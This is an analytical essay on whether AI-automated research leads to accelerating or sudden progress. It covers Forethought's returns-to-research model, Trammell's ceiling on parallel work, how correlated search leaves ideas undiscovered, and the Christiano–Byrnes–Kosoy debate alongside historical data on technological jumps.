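S is the level of the software, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, and C is the computing power available for experiments. The exponent α is the weight of thinking relative to computing power, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means more thinking, so L grows in proportion to S. With C fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to S^(λα − β). Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, or in other words if

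r = λα/β

is greater than 1. Forethought's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give r = 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the one before, until the software approaches its limits. The uncertainty is large, and Forethought allows r to be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6.

Forethought derived r from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision, in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort, and adjusted it for differences such as fixed computing power. It did not calculate r from a measurement of λ, and says it knows of no good evidence for λ's value. Duplication among human researchers has already lowered the historical figure, but AI copies might duplicate each other's work more than people did. If that made their λ 0.4 instead of 0.6, r would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

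Faster thinking avoids much of this problem, because a researcher who works quickly can see the result of one experiment before choosing the next. Forethought considers AI that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast, which multiply to about 15. Lowering λ to 0.4 would reduce the factor from extra copies to 2.0, but the combined factor would still be about 11.

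### Correlation and λ

The expression n^λ looks like n^(1−ρ), the approximate number of independent normal draws that would have the same expected best as n draws with correlation ρ. Setting λ = 1 − ρ would make Forethought's λ of 0.6 equivalent to a correlation of 0.4. Forethought doesn't make this comparison, and the comparison fails in several ways.

In Forethought's model, n^λ helps determine the speed of progress, whereas n^(1−ρ) describes the best result from a single batch of attempts. As n rises from a thousand to a million, n^0.6 grows 63-fold, but the expected best of normal draws with a correlation of 0.4 rises only from 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations.

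Returns to extra copies can also differ widely at the same correlation. If a breakthrough is extremely unlikely for any one copy, doubling the number of copies nearly doubles the chance of a breakthrough, even with normally distributed draws and a correlation of 0.4, as if λ were close to 1. If the copies choose from a small pool of ideas and have already tried nearly all of them, doubling their number adds almost nothing, and λ would be close to 0.

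λ also has to cover obstacles other than similarity, such as the time researchers spend coordinating. A thousand completely different researchers might still all have to wait for one training run to finish. Measuring how alike copies are is therefore not enough to determine λ.

### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

With a fixed λ above zero, enough researchers can produce any speed of progress. At λ = 0.6, increasing research input tenfold takes 46 times as many researchers, and increasing it a hundredfold takes about 2,150 times as many. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) argues that such unlimited speed is implausible because only so much parallel work is useful at any given time.

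Two identical factories can make twice as many goods as one, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Researchers also need the results of some steps before they can begin others. In Trammell's example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

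AI researchers cannot run every possible experiment at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter could take only two values. Researchers have to choose what to try, and they choose better after seeing earlier results. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other and combine what they find.

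Trammell calls the tools for using research input in parallel "parallelization technology". Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example, and an accurate factory simulator would be another. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the research input or the parallelization technology. If current tools can make use of only 10,000 copies, a million copies will achieve no more than 10,000 would.

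This changes the condition for runaway progress. Forethought's approach compares how quickly software has improved with how quickly research effort has grown. Trammell agrees that if software has improved more slowly, progress won't run away. But if it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. He describes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research input grows, the ceiling makes no difference and the usual conclusion holds.
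- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technology that the research is improving, progress still runs away, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

These cases are hard to distinguish using past data. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the ability to use them, so the ceiling would have had little effect on historical growth. It could start to matter only when AI makes researchers abundant.

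Similarity among copies is one reason the ceiling might be low. Trammell writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies' biases would be highly correlated. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. The two men disagreed deeply about the theory, and a hundred people with Einstein's doubts might all have neglected the same approach. The comparison is only an illustration, but the measurements of similar answers and errors suggest that current models have a milder form of this problem.

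Trammell doesn't expect the problem to be permanent. Neural networks are far easier to alter than human brains, so he thinks further training could eventually make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team of the same size. Copies can also share code and results without years of education, which could greatly raise the limit when AI first takes over research.

The lab that runs the copies would have a good reason to invest in variety. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a team stays close to its rival partly because the rival gets some of the benefit when the team tries something different. A lab that owns every copy benefits from the best result whichever copy finds it. To benefit from variety, though, the lab would need to give the copies different judgments about what to try without making those judgments much worse, which is probably harder than giving them different personas.

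Trammell suggests an experiment to find the ceiling on gains from parallel work. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making it cheaper to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Fixing the period would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents begin mostly to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number.

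Running the test with copies of one model, and again with a mixture of equally capable models, would help identify why improvement levels off. If the mixed group kept improving at sizes where the copies had levelled off, the copies' similarity would be the likely cause. If both levelled off at the same size, the cause could be the time experiments take, poor coordination, or errors that all the models share.

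## What correlated search leaves undiscovered

Researchers who think alike try some ideas many times and others not at all, whether they are a thousand labs with similar training or a thousand copies of one AI model. Someone who thinks differently can still try the neglected ideas, so a field with a long record of attempts may still have large improvements left to find. A few simple cases with invented numbers illustrate how much can be left.

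### New draws against an old frontier

Two fields have each made 1,000 attempts, and the quality of ideas in both follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the first field, all the attempts were independent draws. In the second, researchers mostly copied each other, so their attempts contain only 50 distinct ideas. Someone then makes 50 new, independent draws in each field.

The expected best of n independent exponential draws is close to log n + 0.58, where log is the natural logarithm. If k independent draws produced the current frontier and m new ones follow, the expected rise is therefore about

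log(k + m) − log k = log(1 + m/k).

In the copying field k is 50, so the new draws raise the frontier by 0.69 on average, compared with 0.05 in the independent field, where k is 1,000. Counting the copying field's attempts as 1,000 independent draws would underestimate its average rise by a factor of about 14.

A heavy tail makes the difference more striking. The best of n draws from a power law with exponent α grows as n^(1/α), as Majumdar and colleagues show, so m new draws multiply the frontier by about (1 + m/k)^(1/α). With a Pareto tail of exponent 2, the expected frontier rises by 41% in the copying field and by 2.5% in the independent one. With exponent 1, which is within the range that Scherer and colleagues fitted to the rewards from innovation, the typical frontier doubles in the copying field and rises by 5% in the independent one. With normal draws, the expected frontier rises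 by 0.26 standard deviations in the copying field and by 0.014 in the independent one.

The copying field gains more from the new draws because it starts from a lower frontier. Under the exponential distribution, its expected frontier is about 3 units lower than the independent field's. Fifty new draws make up less than a quarter of that difference, and making up all of it would take 950.

The number of past draws matters here only because nobody knows how the frontier compares with ideas nobody has had yet. If the distribution F were known, the chance that a new draw beats a frontier at level B would be 1 − F(B), however many attempts it took to reach B. Because F is unknown, people judge how hard the frontier is to beat by how much work went into reaching it. Counting copies as separate attempts therefore makes the frontier look harder to beat than it is.

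### How often and how far

The average rise depends on how often a new draw beats the frontier and by how much. Since every draw is equally likely to be the best, the next one has a 1 in 51 chance of setting a record in the copying field and a 1 in 1,001 chance in the independent one. New draws therefore set records about twenty times as often in the copying field.

Under an exponential tail, the records themselves are no larger. When a draw exceeds the frontier, the excess follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, wherever the frontier stands. Kortum notes that only the exponential has this memoryless property. The expected rises of 0.69 and 0.05 therefore equal the average numbers of records in 50 new draws, because each record adds one unit on average.

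With other tails, the size can change as well:

| Distribution of quality | Average size of the next record after 50 independent draws | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.019 | 0.001 |
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Pareto (exponent 2) | 6.3 | 28 |

If quality has a ceiling, the well-searched field is already close to it, so future improvements will be more frequent and much larger in the copying field. Under the Pareto distribution, the copying field's improvements are smaller in absolute terms because its frontier is lower, but improvements in both fields are equally large relative to the frontier they replace.

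So for exponential and Pareto tails, correlated search leaves more improvements undiscovered, but the typical improvement is no larger than in a field of independent researchers. Improvements of every size become more frequent, including very large ones. In the exponential example, the chance that 50 new draws raise the frontier by at least 3 units is 4.7% in the copying field and 0.25% in the independent one.

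### A limited pool of ideas

The supply of new ideas may also be limited. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ideas, again with exponentially distributed values. If researchers make 1,000 tries and choose an idea at random each time, they repeat some ideas and cover about 63% of the pool. If they all choose from the same 200 ideas, they try nearly all of those, which is about 20% of the pool.

The best idea in a pool of N is worth log N + 0.58 on average. If researchers have tried a share c of the pool, and the ideas they tried are no better or worse than the rest, the best one they have found is worth log(cN) + 0.58. The expected gap between the two is

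log N − log(cN) = −log c.

| How researchers choose their 1,000 tries | Coverage | Chance that the best idea is untried | Untried ideas better than the best found | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | 63% | 37% | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 900 from a favoured 200 ideas, 100 from the rest | 29% | 71% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| All from the favoured 200 | 20% | 80% | 4.0 | 1.6 |

If idea values follow a Pareto distribution with tail exponent 2, the best idea in the pool has an expected value 26% higher than the best idea found when researchers choose at random, and about 2.2 times that of the best found when they keep to the favoured 200. If values are normally distributed, the gaps are 0.13 and 0.50 standard deviations, respectively.

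When a few unconventional researchers make a tenth of the tries outside the favoured 200, the expected gap falls by almost a quarter.

A field can do better than random choice, because a thousand researchers who never repeated each other would cover the whole pool.

### Where the crowd gathers

The formula −log c assumes that researchers choose ideas without regard to quality. Real researchers try to pick good ones, and even moderate skill shrinks the expected gap. If the 200 favoured ideas are worth 25% more on average than the other 800, the chance that the best idea is untried falls from 80% to about 50%, and the expected gap falls from 1.6 to about 0.7. If they are worth twice as much, the chance is below 4% and the gap is about 0.04. If the other 800 are worthless, there is no gap.

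A field that ignores most ideas may thus have explored badly or chosen well, and we can't tell which from the share of ideas it ignores. We need to know whether its researchers crowd around the best ideas or around ideas that are merely good.

Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, explain how rational people can crowd around projects that are good but not the best. In their model, several people choose among projects of unknown value over two periods. Everyone sees the results of the first period before choosing again, and people who choose the same project each receive its full value.

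For example, suppose each project is worth 0 with probability 50%, 60 with probability 30% and 100 with probability 20%. If there are five projects and nobody knows anything about them, people try all five in the first period and earn 38 each on average. In the second period, everyone switches to the best project, which is worth 85 on average. Each person earns an average of 123 over the two periods, and the group has a 67% chance of finding a project worth 100.

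If everyone instead learns at the start that one project is worth 60, trying another lowers a person's expected earnings by 22 in the first period and raises them by only 8 in the second, from a 20% chance of earning 40 more. So nobody explores. Everyone earns 120, which is only slightly less than without the information, but no one finds a project worth 100. Each person ignores what a discovery would be worth to the others, as Mandler's scientists do.

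Hoelzemann and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with five projects. When they revealed a medium-value project, total payoffs were 5% lower than without the information, and groups were 56% less likely to find the best outcome. Revealing a poor project made no significant difference, and revealing the best one helped.

They then looked at research on the genetic causes of 3,864 diseases. If scientists had found a moderately promising gene for a disease before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than for diseases where every early finding was weak. The moderate finding delayed a breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years, on top of a usual wait of about 20 years.

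Diseases with a moderately promising gene could differ from other diseases in ways that also affect later breakthroughs, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used the fact that scientists tend to start with genes that mice also have, because those are cheaper to study. Whether those early genes turn out to be promising for a particular disease is partly luck, and the result held when they relied on this variation. The effect was weaker but still present where competition was stronger. This is better evidence than most that crowding can leave good ideas untried, though it comes from a single field.

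Crowding can hurt a search even when the crowd's judgment is better than any individual's. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) calculates this effect exactly for eight people looking for a prize in one of 16 boxes. Each person gets a clue that points to the right box 20% of the time and can open one box.

| How the eight people choose | Chance that somebody finds the prize |
|---|---|
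| Everyone opens the box that the combined clues favour | 38% |
| Everyone opens a different box and ignores the clues | 50% |
| They see all the clues and compete, and winners split the prize | 60% |
| Each person follows their own clue | 83% |
| A coordinator assigns the eight most likely boxes | 86% |

Combining the clues almost doubles the accuracy of the best guess, from 20% to 38%. But if everyone acts on that guess, the group opens one box instead of about six. Mixing the two approaches doesn't help. If just one of the eight people abandons their own clue for the group's favourite, the chance of success falls from 83% to 79%, because the favourite is always a box that at least one person's clue pointed to.

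Following one's own clue loses its advantage when too many people share the same clue. Nakajima also considers people who each copy a common clue with some probability. When that probability is 95%, following one's own clue succeeds only 26% of the time, while the coordinator still succeeds 60% of the time by sending people with duplicate clues elsewhere. Competition for a split prize does better than following one's own clue once the probability of copying exceeds about 79%.

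The loss from crowding disappears when the evidence is strong enough to make the group's favourite almost certainly right. It also shrinks if the group can keep searching. Eight people who open one box together each day will eventually find the prize if they remember which boxes were empty. In research, keeping that record requires people to publish their failures, which they often don't do.

It is harder to know whether the neglected part of science is worth exploring. *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise* (2019) maps combinations of topics in papers and patents, and finds heavily explored regions where another discovery is very unlikely. It suggests using the crowd's past choices to decide where not to look. But its model predicts success only among published combinations. The map also allows for a vast number of nonsensical combinations, and anyone who pursued surprise for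 its own sake would mostly find those.

### Who can reach the neglected ideas

Adding researchers of the same kind does little to close the gap. In the pool example, another 1,000 tries within the favoured 200 ideas would find the one or two ideas that the first thousand missed and raise the expected frontier by less than 0.01. Fifty random tries among the other 800 ideas would raise it by 0.22.

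The same is true of a thousand labs whose normally distributed results have a correlation of 0.5 because they share a common component. If another similar lab joins, it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of setting a new record, because each lab is equally likely to be the best. An outsider whose result has the same distribution but doesn't depend on the common component has a chance of about 1 in 30. On average, the outsider raises the frontier about eighty times as much as the similar lab does. About a dozen independent outsiders would raise it as much as a thousand more labs like the existing ones.

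The outsider can be worth adding even if its approach is less promising than everyone else's. If its results average one standard deviation lower, it is still about four times as likely to set a record as another lab similar to the existing ones. If they average two standard deviations lower, its chance of setting a record is only 0.03%, and the field would do better to add the similar lab.

In this model, the outsider's advantage comes mainly from years when the common component is poor and all thousand labs have done badly. Correlated labs fall short of independent labs by less at extreme levels of quality. They are nearly two thirds as likely to have already passed the level that one draw in a million exceeds. If breakthroughs instead come from copied or confined ideas, as in the earlier examples, the shortfall is much larger even at extreme levels.

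A new lab may be an outsider, and in an early version of Letina's model adding firms never reduces variety. According to *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, hit papers in physics tend to come from scientists with unusual careers or unusual combinations of collaborators. This fits the idea that researchers unlike the rest find what others miss, but it could also be that an unusual career is less risky for able scientists.

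### When ideas build on each other

Researchers can't always try a neglected idea, because the first serious attempt may need data, tools or theory that only earlier work on the same approach would have provided. If each usable result in a neglected area takes ten attempts, 50 attempts there amount to five draws. The expected rise in the copying field then falls from 0.69 to 0.10.

The established approach has also accumulated gains. In the earlier model in which labs build on each other's results, a field that spent half its attempts on copying reached a frontier of 45 after ten rounds. A lone lab that starts from nothing and gains one unit per attempt would need about 45 attempts to catch up, even if everyone else stopped. People who watched only the frontier wouldn't notice this work until it overtook the established approach, and the final step might be small. Progress on a neglected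 approach can therefore look slow and unimpressive even if its ceiling is much higher. It would look like a leap if the lab kept its early results secret, or if the approach had been held back by a single missing component.

When one discovery leads to others, crowding is also less wasteful than the pool example suggests. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) studies a treasure hunt in which a first find leads to further treasures nearby. Players who gathered around the same find wasted effort, because they were competing for only two more treasures. Protecting a first find from rivals improved coordination but substantially harmed the search for later treasures, and on balance the study argues against protection. It also cites the economists James Bessen and Eric Maskin, who argue that an imitator may have valuable ideas that the original discoverer lacks.

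### Advances that lift every lab at once

Correlation also affects when improvements arrive. If an advance raises the common component, every lab's results rise together, and the gaps between them don't change.

The size of the leader's advantage depends only on the private components. From the distribution of the gap between the best and second-best draws, which Majumdar and colleagues give, the leader of ten independent labs with normal results is ahead of the runner-up by 0.54 standard deviations on average. When the labs share a common component, this lead shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ):

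| Correlation ρ | Average lead over the runner-up | Rise in every lab's result when the common component rises by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a typical shared advance moves the frontier more than five times as far as the average distance between the top two labs. That distance is also how far the frontier would fall, on average, if the leading lab closed. In a highly correlated field, losing any one lab therefore affects the frontier much less than a change in the shared method does.

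A shared advance produces a burst of records that then dies down. Suppose researchers have made 1,000 independent exponential draws when a new method adds 3 units to every later result. Each new draw is then about 20 times as likely to beat the old frontier as before, so the best of the 1,000 old draws is only as hard to beat as the best of 50 new ones. The next 50 draws raise the frontier by 0.69 on average, the same amount as in the copying field. The first 1,000 draws with the new method raise it by about 3.0, and the second 1,000 raise it by 0.67.

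A burst of records can come from somebody exploring neglected ideas or from a well-searched field getting a better method, so it does not show that the field had searched narrowly before. One difference is who sets the records, because a shared method improves every lab's results, while a neglected idea at first helps only the lab that tried it.

A field can keep setting frequent records indefinitely without exploring widely if its shared method keeps improving. Wergen (2012), in *Records in stochastic processes*, reviews a model in which the average of the draws rises steadily. Without that rise, the thousandth draw has only a one in a thousand chance of setting a record. With draws from a Gumbel distribution whose average rises by 0.1 per draw, almost one draw in ten sets a record, however long the sequence runs.

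AI may have had an advance of this kind in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In June 2024 the best score was 130.0. OpenAI's o1 reached 142.7 in December, and reasoning models from three other companies followed: DeepSeek-R1 with 139.7 in January 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 141.8 in February and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 144.6 in March. The best score had risen by almost 15 points in nine months, but the four companies' models were within 5 points of each other.

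These dates fit either a shared advance or one lab's discovery that the others quickly copied. Reasoning models may not have caused the acceleration. A separate analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, before OpenAI released any reasoning model. But the length of task AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, began growing faster in October. Progress since then looks more like a lasting increase in pace than a brief burst, perhaps because labs have kept improving the method.

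Leads have been short for most of this period. The Decoder reports that first place on the index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. But Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year from March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. No other company's model released in 2023 came within five points of GPT-4, so one lab can get well ahead when it has something the others lack.

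Frequent changes of leader are weak evidence about correlation. If ten equally good labs each make independent draws, nine records in ten will come from a lab other than the current leader. The same is true if their draws share a large common component. Rapid turnover shows that labs are close in strength, but equally strong labs could be searching in completely different places.

### Counting labs as draws

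Counting each lab as an independent draw is a mistake when the labs' searches are correlated. Suppose twenty labs have looked for a large improvement and none has found it. Before they began, an observer thought there was a 50% chance that such an improvement was within reach. If it was, each lab had a 10% chance of finding it.

If the labs searched independently, all twenty would miss an existing improvement only 12% of the time, so their failure should lower the observer's probability that the improvement exists from 50% to about 11%. If all twenty tried the same thing, they made one draw, which would miss the improvement 90% of the time. The probability should then fall only to 47%. If their attempts were worth five independent draws, it should fall to 37%.

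An observer who counts labs will therefore be too confident that no large improvement remains, and too surprised when an unusual researcher finds one. Counting labs can also lead the observer to underestimate how much has been searched, since five labs that each run a thousand unrelated experiments make far more draws than a hundred labs that repeat one another's work.

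## Overlooked improvements and the argument for smooth AI progress

Much of the disagreement about whether AI will improve smoothly or in leaps is about how thoroughly researchers have searched for better methods. If they have searched well, no lab is likely to stumble on a method far better than everyone else's.

### Christiano's argument from competition

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for smooth progress in a 2018 essay and in a 2021 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects some AI system to leap far ahead of its predecessors. Christiano thinks such leaps are rare in any technology that many people are already trying to improve.

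He gives two reasons, and thinks either would make a leap unlikely. First, making something valuable usually takes a great deal of work, so a single clever idea seldom has a large effect by itself. Second, larger rewards attract more people, who find the easy improvements early. He considers the first a strong empirical fact about technology and is slightly less certain of the second.

One of Christiano's examples is the board game Go. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs improved by about one stone (a unit of playing strength) a year, with very little funding. Then the AI lab DeepMind put a large team and far more computing power on the problem. Christiano's best guess is that its strongest program was about ten years ahead of the old trend. He thinks such jumps happen when a large lab enters an area where individual programmers had done the work, and that AI labs can't repeat them in a field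 where their rivals have already spent enormous sums. Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked the measure in hindsight to make progress look predictable. Christiano answered that the graph of one stone a year dated from 2014, before DeepMind's success.

Christiano also expects advance warning. A new method usually starts out worse than the old one but improves faster. In a small field, nobody may notice the new method until it takes the lead, but in a large one, people start investing well before then, so observers can see it catching up.

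He argues only that smooth progress is likely. In 2021 he still gave about a 30% chance to the world economy doubling within one year without first doubling over four years, and 10% to 20% to something like Yudkowsky's more extreme scenario.

### How long a better method can go unfound

Suppose a much better method has just become feasible, and researchers make k effective draws a year, each with a small chance q of finding it. They will find it after about 1/(kq) years on average. With 1,000 effective draws a year and a 1 in 1,000 chance per draw, the average wait is one year. If the 1,000 attempts are so alike that they count as only 50 effective draws, the average wait is 20 years.

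The wait matters because computers, data and tools improve in the meantime, which may raise what the method could achieve. Its results will probably be close to the existing trend if the wait is one year, but could be far above it if the wait is twenty.

Christiano's point about rewards amounts to the claim that k is large wherever there is a lot of money to be made. Correlation could weaken this part of his argument, because money can attract a thousand labs that search in many of the same places.

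But a large k isn't enough for smooth progress. If the quality of ideas has a Pareto tail, each new record exceeds the old frontier by as large a factor after a million draws as after a hundred. Christiano therefore also needs his other point, that one idea is seldom worth much by itself, which in effect means that the gains from single draws have a thin tail.

### Byrnes's undiscovered method

Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a far more powerful kind of AI is still undiscovered, citing the human brain as evidence. He thinks most of human intelligence comes from the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, and nobody yet knows how it works. People invented farming, computers and rockets with one brain design, specified by a fairly small genome.

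Byrnes doesn't expect large language models to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He expects a method that hasn't been discovered yet to reach it with very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. Once the method does anything impressive that hints at general intelligence, he thinks another 0 to 30 person-years of research might take it to superintelligence.

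An obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rather rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. But he lists some examples: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, arguably nuclear chain reactions, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has its thickest part closer to the player's hands. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that a solution can be hard to find and still look simple afterwards.

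Mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI in November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. The example still supports Byrnes's narrower point, because a proof existed all that time and neither money nor fame was enough for people to find it. We can't tell from it whether a small group with one good idea could have found a proof much earlier.

This is mainly a claim about q, the chance that any one draw succeeds. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, even 1,000 effective draws a year would take about a century to find the method. Byrnes's argument therefore doesn't require researchers to be alike. Correlation would help his case, though, because easier ideas could then stay hidden for as long. With only 50 effective draws a year, an idea that one draw in 5,000 would find also takes about a century.

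The brain is good evidence that people have more to discover about learning algorithms. It is weaker evidence about how large the next improvement will be, since researchers could learn from the brain a little at a time.

The bat and the suitcase are better examples of correlated search than the Riemann hypothesis. Manufacturers had the materials and skills long before they made the improvements, and presumably they mostly copied one another's designs. But luggage companies spent far less on research than AI companies do, so Christiano could reply that few people had looked. Bitcoin also came from a small community, though Yudkowsky uses it to make a different point. No earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions, so no weaker version gave investors much warning.

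Rob Bensinger, who joined the 2021 debate, argued that even a perfectly efficient market can't take account of facts nobody has discovered. A market could fund every known approach at the right level, and new physics could still surprise people. Rohin Shah, another participant, replied that if new discoveries seldom have an immediate large effect in other fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. He would start from a probability of about 5% that a discovery would have such an effect in AI, and change it only if he learned of a specific way AI differs from those fields.

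### Would the first version already be far ahead?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that what happens after somebody has the idea matters more. He expects researchers to have a weaker version first, perhaps one they can combine with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much larger computer cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

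An AI method can have a simple core and still take a long time to develop. Greenblatt says a guide of about 30 pages could convey much of what makes modern language models work, yet it took many years of research to get from the basic ideas to today's models. He also says his expectation of gradual progress doesn't depend much on language models improving all the way to superintelligence.

Byrnes doubts that anyone could usefully add parts of the new method to a language model. He thinks the cortex is the essential part, and that AI developers already know about the brain's other useful tricks. A half-finished version would do only things that language models can already do, so it would impress nobody until the work was almost complete.

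Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small changes, so the brain must have come from many innovations that were each useful at the time, but added that one of them could still have produced most of the value. A third person compared the problem to copying a steam engine. Engineers developed the steam engine through many cruder working engines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

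If Greenblatt is right, the first draws with the new method fall below the frontier and later ones gradually pass it. A low effective number of draws in the past would then delay the new method but not make its arrival sudden. If Byrnes is right, nearly all the progress happens out of sight. The evolution of the brain can't settle which of them is right, because AI researchers may discover the brain's parts in a different order from the one in which they evolved.

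Byrnes expected language models to help find the new method only in the way that earlier research tools, such as software libraries and search engines, had helped. This supporting claim has held up poorly, because in 2026 AI models supplied the central ideas for several major results in mathematics and computer science. An AI model could therefore be the researcher who makes the missing draw. Byrnes wasn't sure this would matter to him, since his concern is what happens after the discovery.

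### Where one field ends and another begins

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, objected that Christiano's argument gives different answers depending on how broadly one defines a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but many more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. Someone who expects crowded fields to progress smoothly can explain the Wright brothers' success by saying that their field wasn't crowded.

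The same could happen in AI. Suppose a small group makes a great advance with an approach that Kosoy calls Technology X. Afterwards, a defender of the argument could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. This would be true, but it would not have helped anyone predict whether AI would advance smoothly.

Kosoy's objection is about which attempts to count in k. If AI researchers make 1,000 independent attempts a year, but only five explore the area that contains the better method, then k is 5 for that method. If each relevant attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, the average wait rises from one year to 200. This can happen even if the other 995 attempts have nothing in common except that they explore other areas.

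Khanbayov and Kurban's counts show that researchers still publish plenty of AI papers on topics other than language models. But nobody knows what Byrnes's missing method is, so we can't tell how many of those papers were attempts at it.

Christiano answered by looking at the history of technology as a whole. Fusion, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors could each have had their own Technology X, so if small groups often overtook large industries with an unexpected approach, we should see it in the history of these fields. He thinks such cases account for only a minority of progress. Others in the discussion made the related point that anyone citing successful startups must also count the many that fail. They also noted that progress in narrow fields is naturally more erratic, and that combining many fields evens out the jumps.

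That last argument depends on how one combines them. Kosoy pointed out that the Manhattan Project might look like a small jump in an average of all military technologies, even though its subfield had an outsized effect. She also suggested that a new idea often changes the rate of progress more than the current level. Christiano agreed that separate technologies exist and that some improve faster than others. He thought it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different within 20 years but unlikely within five. They disagree more about how early people could see a new approach coming than about whether one will come.

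### How often technologies have jumped

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts tried to measure how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. It collected historical data on 38 trends, such as building height, the strength of chess programs and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it came. If a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is worth 95 years.

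Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years. Twelve had a jump of more than a century that was also clearly outside the previous trend. Ten events caused all of these large, clear jumps, which on average accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because its researchers deliberately chose trends that they thought might contain jumps. *a prior for technological discontinuities* finds big jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies it examines. It guesses that about four, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and clear jump, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' own trends. Christiano's rough guess was that big jumps provide around 10% of progress on problems in computer science. Although these figures measure different things, they all suggest that large jumps are unusual but not extremely rare.

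Most of the ten events described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) had little to do with anyone overlooking a good idea. The *Great Eastern*, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which German forces used in the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, but it was inaccurate and its barrel needed frequent replacement. Perhaps others could have built something similar earlier but saw no reason to.

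A crowded race can still produce a sudden leap if the technology has to pass a threshold before it is useful. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was made in an open competition for a newspaper's cash prize. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for the fastest crossing until they could fly far enough to cross the ocean. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners.

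Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a better example of correlated search. From 1957, physicists had a successful theory that they took to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a superconductor near that limit in an unexpected kind of material, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen. A related ceramic reached more than 90 kelvin the following year. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

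A shared theory can steer a whole field away from the same ideas, much as a moderately promising gene did in disease research. The superconductors also partly support Christiano and Greenblatt, because the first ceramic was only slightly better than earlier materials. It gave observers a warning, but only one year before the large improvement.

Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. This fits Kosoy's suggestion that new ideas change how fast a field moves.

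The study has not yet established whether competition itself makes progress smoother. Grace lists as an open question whether jumps are rarer when people put more effort directly into improving the thing measured. They may be rarer, since features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend on average, while all other measures had 0.7. Features are often not what people most want to improve, so they may have attracted less direct effort. The rating of the best chess program, which many people did want to improve, had no jump worth ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018.

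### Neural networks before 2012

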